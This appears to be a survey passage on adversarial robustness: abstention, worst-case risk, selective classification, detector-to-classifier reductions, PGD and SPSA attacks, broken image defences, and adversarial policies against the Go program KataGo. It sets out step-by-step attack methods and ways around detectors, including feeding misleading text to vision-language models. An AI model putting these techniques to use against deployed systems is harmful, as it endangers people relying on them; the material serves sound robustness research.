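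The evidence so far is discouraging for using a program instead of human judges to decide which pictures are ambiguous. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), people relabelled a set of synthetic digits designed to be ambiguous. They disagreed among themselves on 80.52% of the digits, as intended, but for about a third of the set, the majority chose a different digit from the one the dataset gave as most likely.

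### Harm from ambiguous inputs

The rule that only unambiguous inputs count also excludes many inputs. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares the answers of eight models with those of human annotators on two standard collections, one of CIFAR-10 photographs and one of facial expressions. On 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight models gave the same answer while the annotators were divided. If "unambiguous" means that nobody in a large group dissents, more than half of the photographs fall outside $U$. A panel of three would exclude fewer images, because it is less likely to include a dissenter. The boundary of $U$ therefore depends on how many people are asked, so any result about $W_U$ should be reported with the panel size.

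The contest ignores whatever a model does outside this boundary. Brown and Olsson give a bird riding a bicycle as an example of an image they would discard, so a model could answer "bicycle" with complete confidence without penalty. This is harmless in a contest about birds and bicycles, but the dangers that Brown and colleagues use to motivate the contest are different. One is a self-driving car whose vision system reports with high confidence that nobody is in front of the car when somebody is. People are often half hidden behind parked vans or cut off by the edge of the camera's view, and the contest's rules exclude such pictures. Another is a home assistant that sends a private message to the wrong person because it misheard the name. If the owner mumbled, a panel of listeners might well disagree about the name, in which case the recording would not count.

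An attacker who wants to cause such harm has no reason to avoid ambiguous inputs and may prefer them. The lack of an agreed answer is a reason to leave these inputs out when testing a model's labels, but not when testing its confidence. If half of the judges see a pedestrian and half see a shadow, a system that is certain of the shadow has failed, and the judges' answers would reveal it. Their answers on the contest's four-level scale already provide the information needed to test for this. Current models would probably do badly, since *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* found only weak to moderate correlations, between 0.24 and 0.55, between the models' uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement. It is harder to decide how much disagreement should count as doubt, because that depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A car should brake if one judge in ten sees a pedestrian,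 but a program that sorts holiday photographs can safely guess.

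## Letting the model abstain

A model that may decline to answer has an easier worst case. It doesn't have to recognise every picture that people recognise and only has to avoid giving any of them a wrong label. If $\bot$ stands for abstaining, its worst-case risk over the unambiguous inputs $U$ is

$$W_U^{\bot}(\theta)=\sup_{x\in U}\ \mathbf{1}\big[m_\theta(x)\notin\{H(x),\bot\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The risk is 0 if the model never makes a confident mistake. A program that abstains on every input achieves this without looking at a single picture, so the number means little unless one also knows how often the model answers.

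### Risk and coverage

Chow studied classifiers with a "reject option" as early as 1957, in work on character recognition. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and described a trade-off between risk and coverage. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, define a selective classifier as a pair of functions. The function $f$ gives a label, and $g$ is 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the share of ordinary inputs that the model answers, $\phi=\mathbb{E}[g(x)]$, and the selective risk is the average loss on those inputs:

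$$R(f,g)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)\big]}{\phi}.$$

Their method starts from a trained network and ranks images by the network's highest output score. It then searches for a cutoff at which a statistical bound on the error stays below a chosen target, with 99.9% confidence. They tried it on a network that classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 93.54% accuracy. With a target of 1%, the network answered 78.6% of about 5,000 test photographs and got 0.92% of those wrong. That is roughly 36 errors, compared with about 320 if it had answered every time. It abstained on about 1,070 photographs, and would have labeled some 780 of them correctly. With a target of 5%, it answered 96%.

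One can fix the risk and maximise coverage, as here, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) treats these as two versions of the same problem. The bird-or-bicycle contest fixed coverage at 80% and allowed no errors.

The 1% guarantee holds only for photographs from the same distribution as the ones used to set the cutoff. An attacker can look for one of the 36 errors and submit it repeatedly. Output scores are also unreliable on strange inputs. Brown and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that networks gave high-confidence labels to images that people could not recognise. Such images lie outside $U$, but they show that a network's score can stay high on inputs unlike anything in its training data. When that happens, a cutoff on the score is useless. Brown and colleagues concluded that trusting only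 high-confidence outputs could not make the systems of 2018 safe.

### The incentive to abstain on anything unusual

*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains why any limit on errors needs a coverage requirement. A model can avoid all errors by rejecting every input, and it can avoid all rejections by giving every input the same label, so it is only hard to limit both at once. The coverage requirement has to apply to ordinary inputs because an attacker's inputs may be so unlike the training data that no learner could know their labels.

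One objection to this is that defenders will do best by abstaining on anything unlike the images used to measure coverage. At the extreme, a team could submit many models, work out from the results which images are in the private test set, and answer only those. The contest's organisers reserved the right to run further tests to guard against this, citing a newspaper report about a Baidu team barred from another AI competition.

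A model that abstains on unusual pictures without cheating would succeed by the standard of Brown and colleagues, who explicitly accept a defence that abstains on every adversarial input. Building it would be a real achievement, because it would have to recognise unusual pictures even when an attacker is trying to make them look familiar. But the objection is right that such a model may be of limited use. It could answer 80% of ordinary photographs and still abstain on every cartoon, every night scene and every rare species of bird. That is tolerable in a phone that then asks for a passcode, but much less so in a car on a motorway.

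A model's rejection rate on the inputs in use, drawn from $Q$, is at most its rejection rate on ordinary inputs, drawn from $P$, plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same set of inputs. If the distance is 0.1, a model that rejects 5% of ordinary inputs will reject at most 15% of the inputs in use. If the two distributions do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the model may reject every input in use.

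### A guarantee for arbitrary test inputs

Abstention makes possible a guarantee against an attacker who may choose any inputs at all. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved it for a learner that sees the whole test set, without labels, before it decides which inputs to answer. The steps are as follows:

1. The learner receives $n$ labelled examples, drawn independently from $P$, and trains an ordinary classifier $h$.
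2. Nature draws $n$ ordinary test inputs, $\mathbf z$, also from $P$.
3. The attacker, who knows all of this and the learner's code, replaces as many of them as it likes with anything it likes. The result is the altered test set $\tilde{\mathbf x}$.
4. The learner examines $\tilde{\mathbf x}$ and chooses the set $S$ of inputs on which it will answer.

The error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\tilde{\mathbf x}}$ is the share of the altered test set that the learner answers wrongly. The rejection rate $\mathrm{rej}_{\mathbf z}$ is the share of the original test inputs that fall outside $S$. Suppose that the correct labels come from some function in a class $C$ with VC dimension $d$. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draws from $P$,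 both of these hold for every altered test set:

$$\mathrm{err}_{\tilde{\mathbf x}}\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \mathrm{rej}_{\mathbf z}\le\epsilon^*,\qquad \epsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

With $d=10$, a million examples and $\delta=0.01$, the bound is about 2%. Halving it takes slightly more than four times as much data. Without an attacker, the error of an ordinary learner falls roughly as $d/n$, which is much faster than $\sqrt{d/n}$. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can beat the $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate by more than logarithmic factors. A companion theorem shows that if the test inputs come from a fixed but arbitrary distribution $Q$, the error rate on new inputs from $Q$ is at most $2\epsilon^*$ and the rejection rate on $P$ is at most $\epsilon^*$, where $\epsilon^*$ has somewhat larger constants than before.

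The algorithm, Rejectron, looks for inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. It searches $C$ for a function that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as many test inputs as possible. If the two functions disagree on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of the test set, Rejectron rejects every input on which they disagree and repeats the search using the remaining test inputs. Otherwise it stops. Each search takes one training run on a constructed dataset. In that dataset, each training example keeps $h$'s label and counts $n+1 $ times, and each remaining test input gets the opposite of $h$'s label.

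In a simple example, the class consists of cutoff rules on the number line, which answer 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. In the training data, the highest input labelled 0 is 4, the lowest labelled 1 is 6, and $h$ puts the cutoff at 5.5. An attacker sets a third of the test inputs to 5. A cutoff at 4.5 fits the training data equally well but labels those inputs differently, so Rejectron abstains on inputs between 4.5 and 5.5. If only a few test inputs were in that range, Rejectron would answer them and might get them wrong.

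The bound on errors follows because the true labelling function is in $C$ and agrees with $h$ on the training data, so it is always among the candidates. When no candidate disagrees with $h$ on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the remaining test inputs, the true function doesn't either. The bound on rejections relies on Rejectron never rejecting a training example. Each round removes more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test set, so there are at most $1/\epsilon$ rounds. A rule built in so few rounds is simple enough that, with high probability, if it accepts every training example, it rejects few other inputs from the same distribution.

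Goldwasser and colleagues also tried the idea on eight handwritten letters. Their attacker took one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 near-copies of it, changing one pixel by at most 4 levels out of 256. The near-copies made up half of the test set. For comparison, they tested *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019), which trains a network to classify and abstain at the same time. It erred on 0.02% of ordinary letters and 76.78% of the adversarial set. The second figure presumably covers only the altered half, since the error rate over the whole set could not be much above 50%. A much simplified relative of Rejectron, which learns to tell training images from test images, kept both errors and rejections low at a suitable cutoff. But thousands of near-copies of eight images are easy to spot, and an attacker with thousands of different mistakes would be a harder test.

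### Where the assumptions fail

Deployed neural networks violate most of the conditions of the theorem.

| Assumption | Deployed neural networks |
|---|---|
| Some function in $C$ gives every input its correct label | Nobody knows whether this is true. If the best function errs at a rate $\eta$ in training and testing, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections both stay below $\sqrt{\eta/8}$, which is 3.5% for $\eta=1\%$ |
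| $d$ is much smaller than $n$ | The VC dimension grows with the number of weights. With $d=1{,}000{,}000$ and $n=50{,}000$, the "bound" on the error rate is about 26, or 2,600% |
| Training always finds the function in $C$ with the fewest errors | Training a network offers no such guarantee |
| Training inputs and unaltered test inputs are independent draws from one distribution | What users submit changes over time |
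| The correct label of an input is one of two and never changes | This is reasonable for birds and bicycles, but not where laws or policies define the labels |
| The learner sees a large unlabelled test set before answering | Cars and chatbots have to answer inputs as they arrive |

*Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) removes the need for a perfect training procedure, but only for simple model classes such as halfspaces, which separate two labels with a flat boundary. *Two Heads are Better than One* (2023) reports that Goldwasser and colleagues' approach performed poorly with neural networks in a practical setting against an attack designed for defences that use the test set.

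Even if every assumption held, the theorem would only limit the *share* of wrong answers, not show that $W_U^{\bot}=0$. If the limit is 2%, an attacker may still get 20,000 wrong answers on a million test inputs, and the guarantee does not stop an attacker who needs only one. It is useful against people who have to succeed often, such as spammers. It also suits tasks in which inputs arrive in batches, such as the daily check for offensive images that Goldwasser and colleagues suggest.

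### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Recent theory no longer requires the learner to see the test set in advance. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) studies a setting where inputs arrive over $T$ rounds, and each is either an ordinary draw or the attacker's choice. The learner isn't told which. It answers or abstains, then sees the correct label. Wrong answers always count against it, but abstentions count only on ordinary inputs.

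The result depends heavily on whether the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. For a learner that does, *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee of at most $d\ln(1+T)/\ln(4/3)$ mistakes, whatever the attacker does, and at most two expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. With $d=10$ and $T$ equal to a million rounds, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes.

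A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel prove that an attacker can force the total number of mistakes and wrongful abstentions to the order of $\sqrt T$, even for a class with VC dimension 1. Their attacker divides the rounds into about $\sqrt T$ blocks, each with its own set of inputs, and only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary. An abstention then has a chance of about $1/\sqrt T$ of falling on an ordinary input, and a guess has a similar chance of being wrong. Either choice adds about $1/\sqrt T$ to the expected total each round, which makes about $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds.

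*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) showed that a learner can keep the total growing more slowly than $T$ for every class of finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then improved the rate to the optimal order, $\sqrt{dT}$. Both results assume that the attacker fixes all its inputs in advance. Comparable bounds against an attacker who reacts to the learner's answers exist only for classes with additional structure, such as linear classifiers. As in the batch setting, the learner makes a limited number of mistakes but doesn't avoid them entirely.

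### Turning a detector into a classifier

Many researchers have built detectors for adversarial attacks, with discouraging results. They assumed that noticing an attack is easier than classifying correctly under attack, as the guarantees above might suggest. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detection methods, several of which failed even against attackers who didn't know about them.

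*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to be suspicious of claims that detectors are robust. A detector here is a classifier that may abstain. It is robust on an ordinary image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$, either gives the same label or abstains. Tramèr shows how to turn a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

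Suppose an attacker changes $x$ into $\hat x$, at most $\epsilon/2$ away. The new classifier runs the detector on $\hat x$ and returns its label if there is one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector does label, and returns that label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is close enough and the detector labels it. Any image $x'$ that the search finds also has the right label, since

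$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}+\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}=\epsilon,$$

and within $\epsilon$ of $x$ the detector never gives a wrong label. The classifier is therefore robust on every image on which the detector was. Error-correcting codes work the same way: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The conversion also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ becomes a detector robust at $\epsilon$ if it abstains whenever some image within $\epsilon/2$ of the input would get a different label. Both constructions require a search over nearby images that is intractable for a neural network, so neither is a practical defence.

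Tramèr used the result to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy at a distance of 8/255 per pixel implies a slow classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best classifier he knew of reached about 79% on CIFAR-10. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that didn't adapt to the detector, and later attacks broke many of them.

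This doesn't prove that the claims were false, because the implied classifiers are extremely slow, and a slow classifier could conceivably be much more robust than a fast one. Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to gain robustness from extra computation when answering, and that the evidence suggests that the main constraint is a shortage of data. That is a reasonable judgement about current methods. The theorem also leaves detection with a real advantage, since a detector covers twice the distance that the implied classifier does. Certified defences show almost exactly this advantage. The best certified classifier had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

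The proof halves a radius and uses a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't apply directly to $U$, which has no radius. But the result still applies to part of the contest's goal. Suppose a model answers 80% of ordinary images correctly and never makes a confident mistake. Take a ball around each of those images, small enough that every picture in it is unambiguous and has the same label. Inside these balls, the model is a robust detector, so Tramèr's construction turns it into a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at half the radius. Defenders therefore still have to solve the problem of small perturbations, even when the model may abstain.

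The reduction also doesn't contradict the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, because Tramèr's detectors judge each image separately, while Rejectron can detect when classifiers that agree on the training data disagree on a large part of the test set.

### Abstention in recent models

Tests of image classifiers that can abstain still focus on small changes to the image. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) uses CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to benchmark models that reject images according to an uncertainty score. It limits attacks to 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm or 128/255 in the $\ell_2$ norm. It also tests common corruptions, but not attackers who can submit any image.

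Language models often fail to abstain even when nobody attacks them. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested leading models on 20 datasets that include questions without a knowable answer. The models abstained correctly almost every time on one dataset and almost never on another, and larger models were no better. Making models reason more improved their answers but made them worse at abstaining. A carefully written system prompt improved abstention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) still describes abstention as poor in its literature review, and notes that fine-tuning can erode it.

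*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) comes closer to an attack. It added misleading text to questions about images and gave open-source vision-language models the option to abstain. Performance tended to fall, most sharply with the misleading text, and the paper concludes that the text had actively misled the models rather than just made them unsure. If performance means the number of correct answers, the fall is weak evidence for this conclusion. A model that abstains on some questions it would have answered correctly, and on others it would have answered wrongly, could score lower while giving fewer wrong answers. To find out, one would have to count wrong answers separately from abstentions, and let the attacker search for text that makes the model answer wrongly instead of abstaining.

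## What a successful or failed attack shows

Attacks are the most direct way to estimate worst-case risk. One successful attack proves that $W_U=1$, but a failed attack doesn't rule that out.

The same is true of local adversarial risk, but because this is a graded measure, researchers can combine evidence from several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a model on 300 of 1,000 test images and a second fools it on 250, with 100 images in both groups. Together they fool the model on 450 images, so the risk is at least about 45%. A third attack could raise this figure but not lower it. No number of failed attacks can bring the upper limit below 100%, because untried inputs might still fool the model on all the remaining images.

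Uesato and colleagues point out that a second attack can also give a lower bound on how much the first one missed. If $f$ is the first attack and $f'$ the second, the model's obscurity to $f$ is at least the difference between the two surrogate risks, $\hat L(\theta,f')-\hat L(\theta,f)$.

If attack $f$ fools a model on 25% of images and attack $f'$ fools it on all of them, then the success rate of $f$ underestimates the worst-case risk on those images by 75 percentage points.

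These lower bounds hold only if the altered images keep their original labels and the test sample is large enough. If an attack fools a model on 90 of 100 images, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on the distribution the images came from is about 82% to 95%.

### Projected gradient descent and SPSA

Take a classifier that gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. An attacker has an image $x_0$ with the correct label $y_0$ and may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. Uesato and colleagues have the attacker minimise the margin,

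$$J(x)=m_\theta(x)_{y_0}-\max_{j\ne y_0}m_\theta(x)_j,$$

which is the score of the correct class minus the best score of any wrong class. Once the margin is negative, the classifier gives a wrong answer.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies on the gradient of the margin, $\nabla J$. For each pixel, this is the rate at which the margin rises as the pixel's value goes up. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute it in one backward pass through the network. The attack then works as follows:

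1. Start from $x_0$ with a small random change that stays within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current image.
3. Move every pixel against the gradient, $x'=x-\alpha\nabla J(x)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.
4. Project the result back into the ball. Any pixel more than $\epsilon$ from its original value returns to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the margin is negative or the steps run out.

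The paper's formula adds the gradient in step 3. This must be a mistake, since adding it would increase the classifier's confidence in the right answer.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, with values 100 and 150, and $\epsilon$ is 8. The margin is 5 and its gradient is $(0.5,\,-0.25)$. With $\alpha=20$ and no random start, step 3 lowers the first pixel by 10 and raises the second by 5. Step 4 cuts the first change to 8, so the image becomes $(92,\,155)$. If the gradient is the same everywhere, the margin falls by $0.5\times8+0.25\times5=5.25$, to $-0.25$, so the classifier is wrong.

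SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, replaces step 2 with an estimate that requires only the model's scores. The attacker draws a random direction $v$, which is a list of $+1$s and $-1$s with one entry per pixel, and runs the model on two images slightly displaced in opposite directions. The estimate is

$$g=\frac{J(x+\delta v)-J(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v,$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the displacement. A single estimate is poor, so the attacker averages many. In the two-pixel example, the direction $(1,1)$ gives the estimate $(0.25,\,0.25)$ and the direction $(1,-1)$ gives $(0.75,\,-0.75)$. Their average is $(0.5,\,-0.25)$, the true gradient.

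A real image has thousands of pixels, so SPSA takes a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues averaged 8,192 directions per step for up to 100 steps, or as many as 1.6 million runs of the model for one image, although many attacks succeeded in fewer than ten steps. But SPSA can detect a slope where the gradient is zero or undefined, because it compares images a small but finite distance apart, while the gradient describes the margin only at a single point.

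The result of an attack can depend on how much computation the attack uses. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA against an undefended ImageNet classifier on 100 images, allowing pixel changes of up to 2 levels out of 255. With 256 directions per step, the classifier still got 29% of the images right, and a researcher who stopped there would have reported that figure as its robust accuracy. With 2,048 directions it got 2% right, and with 8,192 it got none.

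One common check is to run the attack for longer and see whether accuracy levels off. Levelling off shows only that this particular attack has reached its limit. Against a model whose gradient is always zero, for example, PGD levels off at the first step. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) reports this check on a classifier that looks at different parts of an image in turn. With 16 looks, the classifier was more accurate after 1,000 steps of PGD than a standard network was after 100, and most models' accuracy hardly changed beyond 1,000 steps. But Zoran and colleagues say that PGD may not be the best attack on a model that looks repeatedly. Some of their attacked images also put the first condition in doubt. One, made from a photograph of a wallet to get the answer "beaver", contains a visible beaver's head.

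### Five defences attacked again in 2018

Uesato and colleagues used PGD and SPSA to re-examine five published defences. They first repeated an earlier attack on each under the same conditions, so the "earlier attack" figures below differ slightly from those in the original papers. The table gives the share of images that the defended model still classified correctly.

| Defence | What it does | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
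|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression (ImageNet, $\epsilon=2$) | Compresses the image to wipe out small changes | 15% | 0% |
| Random padding and resizing (ImageNet, $\epsilon=2$) | Shifts and rescales the image at random | 36% | Under 1% |
| High-level guided denoiser (ImageNet, $\epsilon=2$) | Cleans the image with a second network | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8$) | Adjusts the image until a generative model finds it more probable | 75% | Under 10% |
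| Adversarial training (CIFAR-10, $\epsilon=8$) | Trains the classifier on attacked images | 47% | Just under 47% |

Two of these defences hid the gradient. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel either has no effect or causes a jump, which leaves no useful slope to follow. PixelDefend runs a long optimisation before it classifies anything, and the gradient shrinks towards zero as an attacker traces it back through all those steps. Inputs that caused wrong answers still existed in both cases, and SPSA found them because it uses only the scores. PixelDefend was so slow to run that Uesato and colleagues tested it on only 100 images, which makes its figure less certain than the others. They suspect that a longer attack would have found more failures.

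Random resizing made the gradient unreliable because the gradient changed with every draw. The earlier attack searched for an image that fooled a fixed set of 21 padding and resizing patterns on average, but such an image may not fool other patterns. The stronger attack drew a new pattern at each step, so it optimized the average margin over all patterns.

The denoiser's gradient was intact, but its designers' "white-box" test had attacked the classifier *without* the denoiser and then fed the resulting images to the defended system. Uesato and colleagues treated the denoiser and classifier as one network, ran ordinary PGD on it, and reduced accuracy from 75% to 0%. The defence had won a public competition after withstanding more than 100 attackers who did not know what they were attacking.

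The attacker's knowledge mattered just as much for a detector built on the same generative model as PixelDefend. The detector flagged images to which the model assigned low probability. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of adversarial ones. When Uesato and colleagues added the model's probability to the attacker's objective, so that the attack searched for images that were both misclassified and probable, the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

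Adversarial training held up. Only 0.2% of images withstood PGD but not SPSA, and the two attacks usually ended with similar margins. Uesato and colleagues take this as a sign that PGD comes close to the true worst case for such networks, but call the evidence "far from conclusive". Agreement between two attacks is reassuring if they would fail for different reasons. SPSA and PGD obtain the slope differently, but both then move downhill from a starting image, so both would miss an error that no downhill path reaches.

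The paper's practical advice is to ask, before running any test, whether the test would find failures if the model had them. This is often easier to answer than whether the model has failures. For example, it was clear without an experiment that an attack on the undefended classifier might miss errors in the defended one.

### When a stronger attacker does worse

An attacker who knows a model's weights can ignore them and copy an attacker who doesn't know them, so the better-informed attacker must do at least as well if both search competently. In some published results, a stronger attacker appears to do worse, which Gilmer and colleagues call "hardness inversion". This is a sign that the stronger attack missed inputs that would have worked.

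Suppose a paper reports 60% accuracy against an attacker who has the model's weights and 45% against one who can only query the model. The 60% figure overstates robustness, because the attacker with the weights could have submitted the other attacker's images and lowered accuracy to 45%. At least 15 of the 60 points come from a poor search for adversarial images. Similarly, an attacker who accepts any wrong label should succeed at least as often as one who needs a particular wrong label.

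Gilmer and colleagues count 18 earlier defences that Carlini and others later showed to be weaker than reported. They don't expect better evaluation habits to solve the problem, because computing norm-ball robustness exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently for every network. Hardness inversion proves that an evaluation is incomplete, but a paper can correctly report that stronger attackers succeed more often and still miss most of the failures.

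### Attacks that leave the norm ball

These attacks all made only small changes to the input. Simple transformations can be enough to cause failures outside the norm ball. In the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, rotations and shifts caused an undefended classifier to make mistakes.

Gilmer and colleagues chose a harder target, a digit classifier that Madry and colleagues had adversarially trained. It was the strongest known defence for MNIST against changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and nobody had broken it within that limit despite many attempts. Gilmer and colleagues dropped the limit and required only that the digit stay readable. They treated every pixel within two steps of a bright one as part of the digit and left it unchanged, but changing the other pixels freely was enough to reduce accuracy to 0%.

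They also tried an attack that needs no knowledge of the model. It draws a line across the digit at a random position and angle, shows the result to the classifier, and tries again if the answer is still right. It needed a median of 6 queries to find an error. If every line had the same chance of working, that chance would be about 11% to 13%. A line might occasionally turn one digit into another, so a few of these errors may be debatable, but this is unlikely to explain a median as low as 6.

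Gilmer and colleagues call the 0% unsurprising, since nobody had designed the classifier for such changes. They add that a larger norm ball wouldn't help, because one large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include pictures of other digits.

An attacker who uses a generative model needs no starting image. Song and colleagues kept their generator fixed and searched for outputs that the classifier got wrong, while *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* retrains the generator against the classifier. The method starts from a generative adversarial network, in which a generator draws images of a requested class and a second network is trained to tell them from real ones. The generator then gets an extra reward whenever the target classifier assigns its image to a class other than the requested one. When the generator was trained from scratch, the two rewards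 eventually pushed its parameters in nearly opposite directions, so the method first trains it to draw realistic digits and only then adds the second reward.

The target was a classifier with a certificate against small changes. People saw the requested digit in 80% of the images that fooled it. Without the extra reward, misclassified images were much rarer, and people confirmed only 66% of them. Workers who had to pick the generated image out of ten missed it about half of the time; they would have missed it 90% of the time if it had been indistinguishable from the rest. The images were readable, but often recognisably artificial. Readability is enough for $W_U$, which doesn't require realism, although one worker's answer is weaker evidence than a unanimous panel's.

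The same paper tested whether a classifier could learn to resist attack. In each round, a fresh copy of the original generator learned to fool the classifier, and the classifier then trained on 80,000 of the generator's images until it got almost all of them right. In the first few rounds, over 80% of the new generator's images fooled the classifier once the generator had trained against it, and the pattern was the same 30 rounds later. The classifier had learned to handle the old images, but a new generator could still find others that fooled it.

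On ImageNet, the retrained generator fooled an undefended classifier more than 99% of the time after 40 training steps. This figure is harder to interpret because it was calculated using the requested class as the correct label, and some of the pictures may no longer have shown anything that people could name. When the attack aimed for particular wrong answers, a standard measure of image quality typically dropped from 70 to 12.

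More recent results also give only lower bounds on worst-case risk. The number of failures that Reznik and colleagues found in robust ImageNet classifiers in 2026 depends on how long they searched, so it is a poor guide to how many exist. For vision-language models, the misleading text in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* gives an even weaker bound, because nobody searched for the most damaging wording.

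### Go, where the rules decide

With pictures, people can always dispute the human label, and therefore whether an attack succeeded. Board games avoid this problem because their rules determine who has won. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. The attacker may only make legal moves. It can run KataGo's network on any position while preparing, but it can't see the weights.

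The attacker is a Go program trained in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, because it is meant to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game and learn little, so training starts against early, weak versions and moves on to stronger ones as the attacker's win rate rises.

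The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary had left stray stones in KataGo's territory, and under the computer Go scoring rules KataGo was set up to use, those stones kept the territory from counting. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. Even in Go, then, what counts as a failure depends on the rules used.

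Wang and colleagues next barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and trained a second adversary. This adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Human experts have learned to use the same attack without a computer's help.

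An adversary of this kind gives a lower bound on exploitability, which is the game-playing counterpart of worst-case risk:

$$\mathrm{Exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}u(\pi',\pi)-v.$$

Here $u(\pi',\pi)$ is the expected result for an opponent $\pi'$ playing against $\pi$, and $v$ is the result with perfect play on both sides. If the players alternate colours, $v$ is 50%. A 97% win rate then means KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

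Wang and colleagues knew beforehand that KataGo had weaknesses, since nobody can compute perfect play in Go. A loss by KataGo would therefore have shown little by itself, because a stronger Go program could also beat it. They looked instead for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to players that KataGo beats. Both of their adversaries lose to amateurs, so they must beat KataGo by exploiting specific blunders.

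### Three defences for Go programs

Go seems a favourable setting for a defence. Go programs play far better than people, the attacker has few legal moves, and human players can quickly learn how to avoid the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each defended program.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of them, starting a small share of training games from positions typical of the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues retrained that adversary, using 8% as much compute as the defence had taken, its win rate rose to as much as 92%. They also found a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*,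 describes the gift as inexplicable.

The second defence consisted of nine rounds of alternating attack and defence. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Some people had suspected that convolutional networks couldn't detect large rings.

| Program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
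|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo of 2022, undefended | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
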